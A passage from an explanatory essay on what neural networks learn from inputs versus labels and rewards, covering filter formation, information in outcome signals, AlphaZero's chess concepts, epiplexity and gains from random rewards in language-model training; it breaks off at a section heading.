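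Real training stops when sensitivity to the weakest components has barely begun to grow. Sensitivity to the strongest has already reached its low final level, so the peak lies between them. The formula's profiles correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those of real networks trained on true labels. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps that gave the best fit in each case, so these correlations test the shape of the curve but not its timing. They also measured how strongly the first layer's outputs at different places were correlated. In the original images, the correlation between points ten pixels apart was above 0.5. Learned filters reduced it to about 0.2, whereas random filters left it almost unchanged.

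### A proof from symmetry

Two years earlier, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, had proved a related result that doesn't require a linear network. They assume that the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the starting weights have no preferred direction, and the labels are random. The covariance of the trained first-layer weights then has the same principal components as the inputs, which they call alignment. This holds for any number of classes, any later layers and any step size.

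The proof uses symmetry. If the sign of every input were reversed along the first principal component, the Gaussian inputs, starting weights and random labels would all have the same distributions as before. Gradient descent would take the same steps with that one sign reversed, so the distribution of the trained weights must also stay the same. If *a* and *b* are a trained weight vector's values along the first and second components, the average of *ab* must equal the average of −*ab*, so it is zero. The same argument works for every pair of components, so the weights have no correlations between components.

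This result determines the components but not how sensitive the filters are to each. In experiments, Maennel and colleagues found that sensitivity first rises with a component's standard deviation and then falls. They had no formal explanation, but Chowers and Weiss's formula also rises and then falls, since it is close to ηtλ for small λ and to 1/λ for large λ.

The proof applies only approximately to photographs, because they aren't Gaussian and their overlapping patches are correlated. The filters still stayed well aligned with the patches when Maennel and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, with either random or true labels. The researchers suggest that true labels have a similar effect to random ones here because a three-by-three-pixel patch is almost independent of the class. For example, a brown patch with a diagonal edge could belong to a cat, a deer or a truck.

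Networks first trained on random labels often learned true labels on new images faster than networks that started from scratch. To find out why, Maennel and colleagues skipped the training on random labels and instead drew starting filters at random from a distribution with the principal components of the data. When they did this for all three convolutional layers of a small network, its accuracy on new images after 100 steps was 40%, compared with 31% from an ordinary start. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 56% and 53%. Input statistics alone therefore provided some of what helps a network learn to recognise objects.

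In some set-ups, training on random labels slowed later learning instead. Maennel and colleagues attribute this to the later layers, whose units became so specialised to the random labels that many stopped responding to new images. The features that don't depend on the labels are mainly in the early layers.

### Labels that do change the filters

If true labels act like random ones because they are nearly independent of single patches, labels that depend on patches should change the filters. Chowers and Weiss tested this by relabeling CIFAR-10. They chose one of the 27 components of the image patches, sorted the images by how strongly that component was present, and divided them into ten equal classes. When they used the fifteenth component, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random ones dropped to around 0.

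In the companion experiment, they kept the ordinary labels and strengthened one component in every patch. The filters changed, and the formula predicted the new profile when given the new variance. Together the experiments show that both inputs and labels can affect the first layer. The labels "cat" and "truck" have little effect on the profile because images in the two classes differ in how their patches are arranged and hardly at all in what single patches contain.

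Labels can sometimes produce a feature only if the inputs have the right structure. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study images composed of patterns, where the label depends on how many patterns from a relevant group are present. They prove that a two-layer network can find the relevant patterns by gradient descent if each is correlated with the label. If every pattern appears independently half the time, no efficient method that learns from averages over examples can do noticeably better than guessing. These methods include the usual forms of gradient descent.

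Suppose an image is labelled +1 if it contains exactly one of two patterns and −1 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, an image with the first pattern has the label +1 half the time, the same as an image without it. Neither pattern alone predicts the label, so gradient descent has no average correlation with either pattern to follow. Suppose instead that half the images contain neither pattern, a quarter contain only the first and a quarter only the second. Every image with the first pattern then has the label +1, and a filter for that pattern reduces the loss at once. The two cases use the same labelling rule and differ only in how common each combination is.

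### Why covariance doesn't fix a filter's shape

The evidence for both explanations concerns sets of filters rather than single ones. Consider two sets of filters for two-pixel patches. One consists of single pixels, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The other consists of a brightness filter and an edge filter, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both have the same covariance:

```
1  0
0  1
```

The two sets also have the same energy profile, but only one contains an edge detector. Mixing any set of filters in this way leaves its covariance unchanged, as both Beaglehole and colleagues and Chowers and Weiss acknowledge. Maennel and colleagues note that the alignment is not obvious from individual filters.

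For very small patches this matters less, because an edge shape can follow from correlations alone. Take a row of three pixels whose statistics are the same from left to right as from right to left. If the end pixels each have a variance of 1, neighbours have a covariance of 0.5 and the two ends have a covariance of 0.25, the table is

```
1     0.5   0.25
0.5   1     0.5
0.25  0.5   1
```

Multiplying it by (−1, 0, 1) gives (−0.75, 0, 0.75), which is 0.75 times the same pattern. So (−1, 0, 1), the top row of the Sobel kernel, is a principal component of these patches. The symmetry alone guarantees this, whatever the exact numbers. Some of the edge detectors that Beaglehole and colleagues report come from patches of three by three pixels, where this explanation may account for much of the result.

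AlexNet's filters are harder to explain. Principal components of an 11-by-11 patch spread over the whole patch, whereas many of AlexNet's stripes fade out within it. The architecture confines each filter to its 121 pixels, but nothing in the covariance makes a filter concentrate on part of that window.

### Why filters become local

In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a two-layer network in which each of 100 hidden units is connected to every pixel, so local filters have to come from training rather than from the architecture. The artificial images were 28 pixels wide and belonged to two classes that differed in the distance over which brightness varied. A function that pushed most pixels towards one of two values gave the images sharp edges.

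The network classified more than 98% of the images correctly, and about half its units learned filters confined to a small region. Ingrosso and Goldt measured this with the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σw⁴ / (Σw²)²

If only one weight differs from zero, the ratio is 1. If all 784 weights are equal, it is 1/784, or about 0.001.

Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance, which look blurry because they lack sharp edges. The network was only slightly less accurate, but its units learned waves across the whole image instead of local filters. The labels, architecture and correlations between pairs of pixels were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from relations among more than two pixels. In a simplified model with one unit, local filters disappeared when they deleted the term for relations among four pixels.

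The sharp edges made local filters possible, but the labels had an effect too. The units that detected the class with longer distances developed local filters, while those that detected the other class learned rapidly alternating patterns.

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, identified a simpler statistic that largely predicts the outcome in this setting. It is the excess kurtosis of a single pixel's brightness, which for a pixel *x* with an average of 0 is

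E[x⁴] / (E[x²])² − 3

where E means the average over images. A pixel that is always +1 or −1 has an excess kurtosis of 1 − 3 = −2, the lowest possible value. A Gaussian pixel has 0. For a pixel that is usually mid-grey and occasionally very light or dark, the value is positive. Lufkin and colleagues found that clearly negative values lead to local filters and clearly positive ones don't. When the value is negative, a region where the weights happen to be larger grows faster than the rest, until one region dominates.

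In Lufkin and colleagues' simulations with 30 different sets of starting weights, the statistic almost completely determined whether the filter became local. The starting weights affected where the filter settled, since the artificial images have the same statistics at every position. Their equation predicted the exact position of the peak from the starting weights in 26 of 28 runs.

Local filters in these networks seem to form differently from those in independent component analysis. On artificial data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, independent component analysis still found local filters, although the theory predicts none for the network. Independent component analysis searches for any departure from a Gaussian distribution, whereas Lufkin and colleagues' network forms local filters only when the departure is of a particular kind. The resemblance between AlexNet's filters and those learned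 without labels is therefore weak evidence that the same process produced both.

Both models leave AlexNet's edge filters partly unexplained. Lufkin and colleagues obtained local filters with no preferred orientation, and they suggest that explaining orientation may require noise in the model. The labels in both studies also depend on how similar neighbouring pixels are, so in this respect they are closer to Chowers and Weiss's artificial classes than to labels such as "cat".

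### Edges that depend on colour

It is also debatable whether a first-layer filter detects edges at all. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, require an edge detector to respond to a boundary regardless of its colours or which side is lighter. A single linear unit can't do this. For example, the earlier four-pixel edge filter gives +1 and −1 for the two opposite edges and 0 for a uniform row. No threshold accepts both edges and rejects the uniform row, because 0 lies between −1 and +1.

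Le and Kayal tested the units of a trained VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, on patches that contained either a boundary between two random colours or random noise. For each unit, they used the threshold that gave the best accuracy. In the first layer, the best unit for each orientation was right about 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best units in the second layer reached 60% to 63%, and those in the third reached 87% to 98%. Only 18% of third-layer units reached 75% for any orientation.

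Many first-layer filters still qualify as edge detectors under the usual, looser definition, as do Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, which also respond more strongly when a particular side of the edge is lighter. Whether stricter edge detectors are more useful depends on the images. Le and Kayal replaced the first layer of a small VGG network with units designed to ignore absolute colour and the direction of the change. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.8% to 77.5%, but accuracy on negatives of the same images, with light and dark reversed, rose from 32.7% to 76.3%.

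The designed units are clearly better for recognising objects in any light. But the ordinary network wasn't trained on negatives, and colour helps to predict the label on ordinary photographs. The labels and images together favoured a less general kind of edge detector.

### When an agent chooses its own inputs

An agent trained on reward influences what it sees, whereas a classifier learns from photographs that someone else selected. Reward can therefore affect the agent's filters in two ways. Like labels, it changes the coefficient of each patch in the sum of patches. It also changes which patches enter the sum, because an agent that learns to go somewhere sees more of what is there.

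A hypothetical robot can choose between two corridors, one with vertical stripes on the walls and the other with equally bold horizontal stripes. Its reward lies at the end of the vertically striped corridor, and it learns to spend 90% of its time in that corridor. The patches it sees then have nine times as much variance along the vertical pattern as along the horizontal one. If Chowers and Weiss's formula carries over to reward, the filters will at first be three times as sensitive to vertical stripes as to horizontal ones. After very long training, they would be three times as sensitive to horizontal stripes, because whitening amplifies rarer patterns. This prediction is rough because the formula assumes a fixed set of inputs and a simple linear network, but it shows how a reward unrelated to stripes could still affect which stripes the filters detect.

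The direct effect of reward probably depends on the environment. In a video game where a white ball moves over a black screen, the patch that contains the ball may largely determine the next reward. This resembles Chowers and Weiss's artificial classes, where the labels depended on the content of patches and changed the filters. A robot that collects pebbles on a beach is closer to the cat classifier, because a single patch of the scene gives little information about whether the robot will find a pebble.

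An experimenter could separate the two effects by recording everything an agent sees during training, then training a second network on the same recording with the rewards shuffled. If the second network developed the same filters, the reward would have shaped them only by changing what the agent saw.

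## How much information an outcome signal carries

Shuffling an agent's rewards would show whether they shaped its filters. There is also a more general argument that an outcome signal carries too little information to shape very much in any system. This is an objection to the premise that enough information comes in to determine a system's features, and its first step is to count the bits in the signal.

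### Bits and surprise

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/p) bits, so surprising events carry more than expected ones. Entropy is the average over all possible events. For a reward that only distinguishes success from failure, where *p* is the probability of success, the entropy is

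H = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt on average, and it does so when half of all attempts succeed. If 1% succeed, each success carries 6.6 bits and each failure about 0.014 bits, so the average is only 0.08 bits per attempt.

The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* compares signals on the task of memorising a number from 1 to N. If N is 1,024, a teacher who states the number supplies log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the teacher only answers "right" or "wrong", the first "wrong" supplies 0.0014 bits, because it rules out one candidate in 1,024. A learner who never repeats a guess then needs about 512 guesses on average. If the teacher answers "higher" or "lower" instead, about ten guesses are enough, since each can halve the remaining range. The post reports that 60 training runs confirmed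 the predicted gap between stating the answer and only marking guesses right or wrong.

A label among 1,000 equally common classes also carries about 10 bits. In his analysis for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that each new token in next-word prediction carries at most about 16 bits, given a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. He puts the figure at about 11 bits for a model that already accounts for how common each token is, and about 3 bits for a well-trained model that also uses the preceding text.

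### The objection from too few bits

At 10 bits each, AlexNet's 1.2 million labels come to 12 million bits, and repeated passes through the same photographs add no new label bits. (The abstract by Krizhevsky and colleagues gives 1.3 million photographs, which would make 13 million bits.) The labels supply about 0.2 bits for each of the network's 60 million weights. The photographs contain far more data. An uncompressed colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 8 bits for each colour value, takes up 1.2 million bits, so ten pictures take up as much space as all the labels.

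One can build an objection to the strong reading from such figures:

1. A trained network's knowledge takes many bits to write down.
2. The outcome signal supplies few bits.
3. Nobody can get more bits out of a source than it supplies.
4. So most of the knowledge came from elsewhere.

The number of weights is a poor measure of the knowledge in a network, which weakens the claim that AlexNet's knowledge takes many bits. The compressed networks that Lillicrap and Kording cite have about 100,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, these take up 3.2 million bits, about a quarter of what AlexNet's labels supply. The labels could therefore have specified a network of that size.

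But a signal can carry enough bits and still tell a network nothing about the task, because entropy measures only how unpredictable the signal is. Random labels also carry 10 bits each, although they contain no information about cats. They may even be harder to predict than true labels, because a network that has learned to recognise cats can predict the next cat's label but can't predict a random one better than chance.

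If everything about a training run except the verdicts is fixed, including the starting weights and all random choices, the bit count limits how many different networks the run can produce. Three yes-or-no verdicts can produce at most eight networks, one for each possible sequence, and *k* verdicts can produce at most 2ᵏ. The bit count doesn't limit how much knowledge each network contains. A single bit can determine whether a computer starts a chess program or a Go program, and those programs may differ in millions of places.

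So we can infer that most of the knowledge came from elsewhere, in the sense that the signal didn't specify most of the details. But the system might not have acquired that knowledge without the signal.

### What verdicts add to a language model

The objection is strongest for language models that have already learned from text and then practise with a pass-or-fail reward. Ord assumes that a chain of reasoning in this kind of training is typically 10,000 tokens long, so one reward per chain supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks he guesses a million tokens per attempt, in which case the reward supplies about a millionth as much information per token as ordinary text.

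Ord warns that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either source. As a rough check on the figure for text, he assumes that GPT-4 had about a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. That gives about 3 bits of storage per token, close to his estimate of the most a model could learn from a token. He also points out that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment has very little value.

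If reward supplies so little, a model should need little space to store what it learns from reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested this with low-rank adapters, which leave a model's weights W alone and train a small correction:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scale. At rank 1, B is a single column of numbers and A a single row, so 2,000 numbers can adjust a table of a million weights. The experimenters trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt received a verdict worth at most one bit, so the training signal carried at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. Training only this adapter worked as well as training all of the model's weights. When the experimenters trained on large sets of written examples instead, small adapters ran out of capacity and fell behind full training.

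The bit count predicts this pattern, but another possible explanation is that a good language model needs only a small adjustment to get better at maths, whatever signal trains it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of the Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, when only 13 of its parameters were trained on an outcome signal. Supervised training on examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well, so the type of signal does seem to affect how large a change training makes.

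Those 13 parameters occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits, about enough to store a five-word sentence. That is too little to hold a course in arithmetic, so they must mostly bring out abilities that the rest of the model already had. Qwen models are an especially favourable case because their earlier training included data that improves their maths, which is why Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its main reward experiments. Some models even improve when trained with rewards that carry no information about correctness.

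*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that reward often produces strong gains within ten training steps, even though a verdict carries only a few bits. It suggests that this is because those bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in text concern other things and act as noise. As evidence, it reports that training a model to copy its own successful answers word by word works less well than reward, even though copying provides a target for every word.

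That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model wrote those answers itself and the only new information is that they were correct. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, REINFORCE makes the same update for a freshly generated correct answer as training the model to copy that answer would, since both raise the answer's log probability. If reward works better in practice, the reason is probably something else, such as what methods with a baseline learn from failed answers.

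The essay is more convincing about when reward works. It agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model must first succeed reasonably often. Suppose an untrained model has to guess one correct token out of 100,000. Being told whether its guess is right provides about 0.0002 bits on average, while being shown the right token provides 16.6 bits. Reward can therefore refine a model that is already close to succeeding, but it would be an impractical way to teach an untrained model English.

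### Counting AlphaZero's games

AlphaZero is a harder case for the objection because it started from random weights and never saw a human game. According to the essay, reward had to supply all the bits in such systems. If so, a machine learned from an outcome signal to play chess better than any person.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes training AlphaZero on chess for a million steps, with 4,096 positions per step and at most 30 positions taken from each game on average. If training used each position once, it required at least 137 million games. A chess game can end in a win, a loss or a draw, so its result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. The results of 137 million games therefore carry at most about 216 million bits, or 27 megabytes.

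The main body of the network has roughly 23 million weights, judging by the size and number of its filters. The game results could therefore carry more than 9 bits per weight, compared with 0.2 for AlexNet. Even if 98% of the games had been draws and the rest split evenly, the results would still have carried about 1 bit per weight. A coarse signal can add up to a lot of information when a program can generate any number of games, so the objection fails on this count.

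Nor did the network learn only from results. It has two outputs: the expected result of the game and a probability for each possible next move. Before each move in a training game, a tree search uses the network to explore 800 simulated continuations and returns its own probabilities for the moves. Training then lowers the loss

L = −(π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …) + other terms

where each π is the search's probability for a move and each *p* is the network's. The other terms include the error in predicting the result. The network thus learns to reach in one glance the choice that the search reached by looking ahead.

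A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's article made this point about AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and estimated the information at hundreds of bits per game. A rough calculation for chess is consistent with this. If a position has 20 legal moves, naming one takes 4.3 bits, so thirty positions from one game supply about 130 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for the result. A full list of move probabilities can carry more information than the name of one move.

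The search's probabilities are themselves a training signal, since they specify what the network should have done. The program calculated them without a teacher, from the rules and the network's current estimates, which improved because the network learned from results. The result was the only score that came from outside, and the search turned it into a much more detailed signal.

The search used the rules to find the legal moves and the position each move would lead to, and the rules also determined who had won. The network's input had a separate eight-by-eight grid for each kind of piece, so the network never had to learn to recognize a bishop from a picture.

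A result that is certain in advance carries no information, as when a beginner plays only grandmasters and loses every time. Self-play kept AlphaZero's results uncertain because its opponent was always about as strong as it was. Every 1,000 steps, the training games switched to the latest version of the network, so the opponent got stronger as the learner did.

### Chess concepts in the layers

McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether AlphaZero's network had learned anything that a chess player would recognise. They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to any position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 if not. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish, a chess program whose designers wrote formulas for features such as king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

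To look for a concept, they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. They penalised the probe for using many units, to limit how much it could compute the concept on its own. For concepts with a range of values, they scored the probe by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always gives the average. As controls, they trained the same kind of probe with the raw board as its input, and with random numbers in place of the concept's values.

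Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's layers than from the board. The probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. A second training run developed the concepts in much the same way. The measurements and the opening moves together give a rough timetable:

| Training steps | Development |
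|---|---|
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The network learns the basic value of the pieces |
| around 32,000 | Probes begin to detect many concepts; king safety, threats and mobility help to predict the network's evaluations |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | It adopts standard openings |
| 128,000 | Its piece values are close to those in chess books |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, looked at games between versions from different stages before he saw these measurements, and his account fits their timetable well. He found that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of what pieces were worth and the version at 32,000 had a solid grasp. Later versions differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king.

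Human concepts entered this study only through the test, not through the network's training games, so finding them in the network is stronger evidence than a similar finding in a language model would be. But a successful probe shows only that a layer contains information about a concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and that the network might contain only something that correlates with the concept. A representation is defined as something the system uses, and the probes don't show that the network uses this information.

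The network may also have learned concepts that no chess player has named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for such concepts in AlphaZero. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent and comparing human games with AlphaZero's indicated that it was new. They turned each concept into chess puzzles, and four of the world's top grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to see whether people could understand and apply the concepts. The search covered only concepts that correspond to simple directions in a layer's activity, so it may have missed others.

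### Planning that nobody built in

Engineers gave AlphaZero its tree search, so its ability to look ahead comes partly from them. But McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network also learned to look at least one move ahead without the search. Probes could predict from its layers whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and they did so more accurately in later layers.

A stronger case comes from an agent that had no search. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. "Model-free" means that the designers gave the agent no simulator for trying out moves. Bush and colleagues used probes to find plans in the agent's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the agent's behaviour changed, which is evidence, missing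 from the chess probes, that the agent uses what the probes found.

The agent's method closely resembled a search working forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal, along several paths at once. The plans appeared in training around the time the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute before moving. A reward for solving puzzles contains no description of such a search. But the agent's architecture had to make one possible, since the agent could use extra time only if its network could run for longer.

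### Rules that already fix the best move

In all these cases, the knowledge seems distinct from the bits in the reward. A small game makes it easier to see why. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who faces one or two stones can take them all and win. A player who faces three must leave one or two, and so loses. A player who faces four or five can win by leaving three. The same reasoning extends to larger piles, so the player to move loses whenever the number of stones is a multiple of three, and otherwise wins by leaving a multiple of three.

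Chess is finite and has no dice, so its rules determine which moves are best in every position before anyone plays a game. Given the rules, the answer to "Is this the best move?" has a probability of 1 or 0. Its entropy is therefore zero, and learning the answer provides no further information in Shannon's sense.

AlphaZero's game results also add 0 bits for anyone who has the moves of the finished game and knows the rules, because that person can work out who won. The figure of 216 million bits applies only to an observer who hasn't seen the moves. Those bits came from random numbers, which the program used to vary its play and which contain no information about chess.

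Kolmogorov complexity, another standard measure of information, gives a similar answer. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A fairly short program can contain the rules of chess, AlphaZero's learning method and a starting number for its random choices. If run for long enough, this program produces the trained weights, so by this measure the megabytes of trained weights contain little more information than the program.

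Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think that a measure on which AlphaZero learned almost nothing is the wrong one for the purpose. They trace the problem to both theories' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could read the rules of chess and know every best move at once. A real player can't, so having the trained network is very different from having only the rules.

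### Making information usable

Usable information is what an observer with limited means can actually extract. One way to measure it is to compare the observer's best predictions with and without some input X:

usable information = lowest average surprise without X − lowest average surprise with X

"Lowest" here covers only the methods of prediction that the observer is able to run.

Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and all four combinations are equally common. The switches together determine the lamp, so they carry 1 bit of information about it in Shannon's sense. An observer who can look at only one switch learns nothing about the lamp, which is on half the time whether that switch is up or down. Now add a device that reads both switches and shows 1 when they differ. The same observer can look at the device instead and predict the lamp perfectly. The usable information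 has risen from 0 bits to 1, although the switches already determined everything the device shows.

McGrath and colleagues suggest a similar view of the layers in AlphaZero. The board already determines whether there is a threat of checkmate, so no layer can add that information in Shannon's sense. But a layer can put it into a form that a simple probe or the next layer can read.

Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, concerns how much structure a limited learner can extract from data. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and runs within a time limit T. The best one makes the following total as small as possible:

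|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the surprise that remains when the program predicts the data. The epiplexity is the length of the program that minimizes their sum. It measures the regularities that save more bits than they take to describe, while the remaining surprise measures whatever looks random to a learner with the same time limit. Random labels have almost no epiplexity because nearly all of their information is remaining surprise.

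Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A simple estimate adds up how far the loss at each step is above its final level. If the loss on successive batches is 10, 7, 5 and 5 bits, the estimate is 5 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 7 bits. A more rigorous method usually gives a figure several times smaller, though the two tend to rank data sets in a similar order. The estimates are therefore better for comparing data sets than for measuring how many bits a network has learned.

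The researchers tried the measure on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off by a fixed rule based on each cell's own state and those of its two neighbours. They started rows of 64 cells at random, ran a rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because the outcome was effectively random for them. With rule 54, they kept improving as they trained, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The starting row completely determines the final row in all three cases, so the final row adds no information in Shannon's sense, even though the models had much to learn with rule 54.

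Another experiment used records of human chess games. Some models read the moves first and then the final position, while others read the final position first and then predicted the moves that led to it. Both versions contain the same information in Shannon's sense. The second was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity, apparently because working backwards requires a better understanding of the board. The difference disappeared with little computing power. What a model can learn from the same facts therefore depends on what it is trained to predict and how much it can compute.

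If knowledge means usable information, a learner can end up with more bits of it than its source supplied. It can start with short rules and end with megabytes of usable chess knowledge, and the difference comes from computation. The objection that the signal carries too few bits therefore fails for AlphaZero. This doesn't restore the strong reading, because the computation used the rules, the search and the network as well as the results, and epiplexity doesn't measure how much each contributed.

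The game of stones shows what the outcome can contribute. If whoever takes the last stone loses instead of winning, a player facing one stone has to take it and lose, while a player facing two or three can leave one and win. The losing numbers become 1, 4, 7 and so on, each one more than a multiple of three. The legal moves are the same as before, but a single bit about who wins has changed the correct strategy for every size of pile. That bit determines which strategy is correct, though a player still has to work the strategy out from the moves.

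## What models learn from rewards that say nothing about correctness

In the game of stones, a learner with the wrong bit about who wins would work out the wrong strategy. Yet some language models get better at maths tests even when a coin toss decides which of their answers earn a reward. The coin carries no information about maths, so something else must explain the higher scores, such as what the model learned earlier, the training method or how researchers score the test.

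### Rewards for checkable answers

Language models often practise on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums, or code that has to pass a test. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A popular method for it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward *r*, which is 1 if the final result is right and 0 if not.
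3. Each answer gets an advantage, A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If only one of four answers is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer's advantage is 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0.

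GRPO is close to REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline, but it also limits updates through clipping. It takes the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once that ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, the reward no longer pushes it further out.

An experimenter can make the reward random by replacing the checker with a fair coin flip for each answer. The rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1) are equally likely and produce opposite advantages, so for any given set of answers, the pushes from the reward cancel on average. One might therefore expect training to achieve nothing.

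### Gains from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true ones. The June 2025 version of the paper by Shao and colleagues also gives the gains from other rewards:

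| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often | 27.1 |
| The right answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| The requested format | 13.8 |

All of these rewards except the first and third are spurious to some degree, because they don't directly track correctness. But only the coin-flip reward contains no information about the answer, because a reward for wrong answers depends on which answers are wrong, and a format reward depends on what the model wrote.

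The same spurious rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2, so Shao and colleagues looked for something peculiar to Qwen. They found that it often solved problems by writing Python-like code, although nothing ran the code. About 65% of its answers contained such code before training, and more than 90% did after training with spurious rewards. Answers with code were more often correct, so writing code more often could raise the score.

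In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Their plain-language summary likewise says that a score can rise this way without the model learning new reasoning skills.

### Does clipping favour old habits?

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. If the limit is 1.2 times a token's previous probability, a token at 50% can rise to 60% before reaching it, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, whatever the rewards are. For Qwen, this would mean writing more code. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that they also trained without clipping and that the results supported this explanation.

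Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its score often rose without clipping and could fall with clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training objective is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation doesn't rule out clipping, because with random rewards the larger part has no constant direction. As a rough illustration, 300 steps of size 17 in random directions typically move the weights a distance of about 294 (17 × √300), while 300 steps of size 1 in a single direction move them 300. A small bias could therefore matter as much as the noise if it never changed direction.

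The runs without clipping are better evidence, and Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) add more of them in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. In one of their studies, every token's ratio stayed within the permitted range at every step, so clipping never took effect. Five of the fifteen random-reward runs with groups of four answers still gained more than ten points. They also note that Shao and colleagues' appendix reports occasional successes without clipping. So clipping isn't necessary for a gain, though it may affect how often gains occur or how long they last.

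### Does the model remember the test?

Another explanation is that the test problems, or close copies of them, were in Qwen's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked MATH-500 for such contamination. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 40% of one problem, it reproduced the rest word for word and solved it. Llama-3.1-8B failed to reproduce the rest of the same problem and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and found that only correct rewards gave consistent gains on them.

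In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that spurious rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. As Mao and colleagues describe the experiments, Yan's group altered activity inside the network and concluded that its middle layers retrieve the memorised answers, while later layers adapt to them. Gains on LiveMathBench, another test, were smaller, and Yan's group tentatively attributes them to better formatting or to abilities the model hadn't been using.

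Contamination probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, but memorised answers can't explain all the evidence. Lambert reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers, where a memorised answer would be wrong. He suspects that Alibaba trained the model on problems with the same wording and different numbers. Such training would still give the model an unfair advantage on the test, but the model would have learned a method that works on new numbers.

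Mao and colleagues also found gains on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. Their model is unlikely to have improved by recalling particular answers, but it had seen many problems of this type, so the result doesn't show that it could solve an unfamiliar kind.

### Do better models have less to lose?

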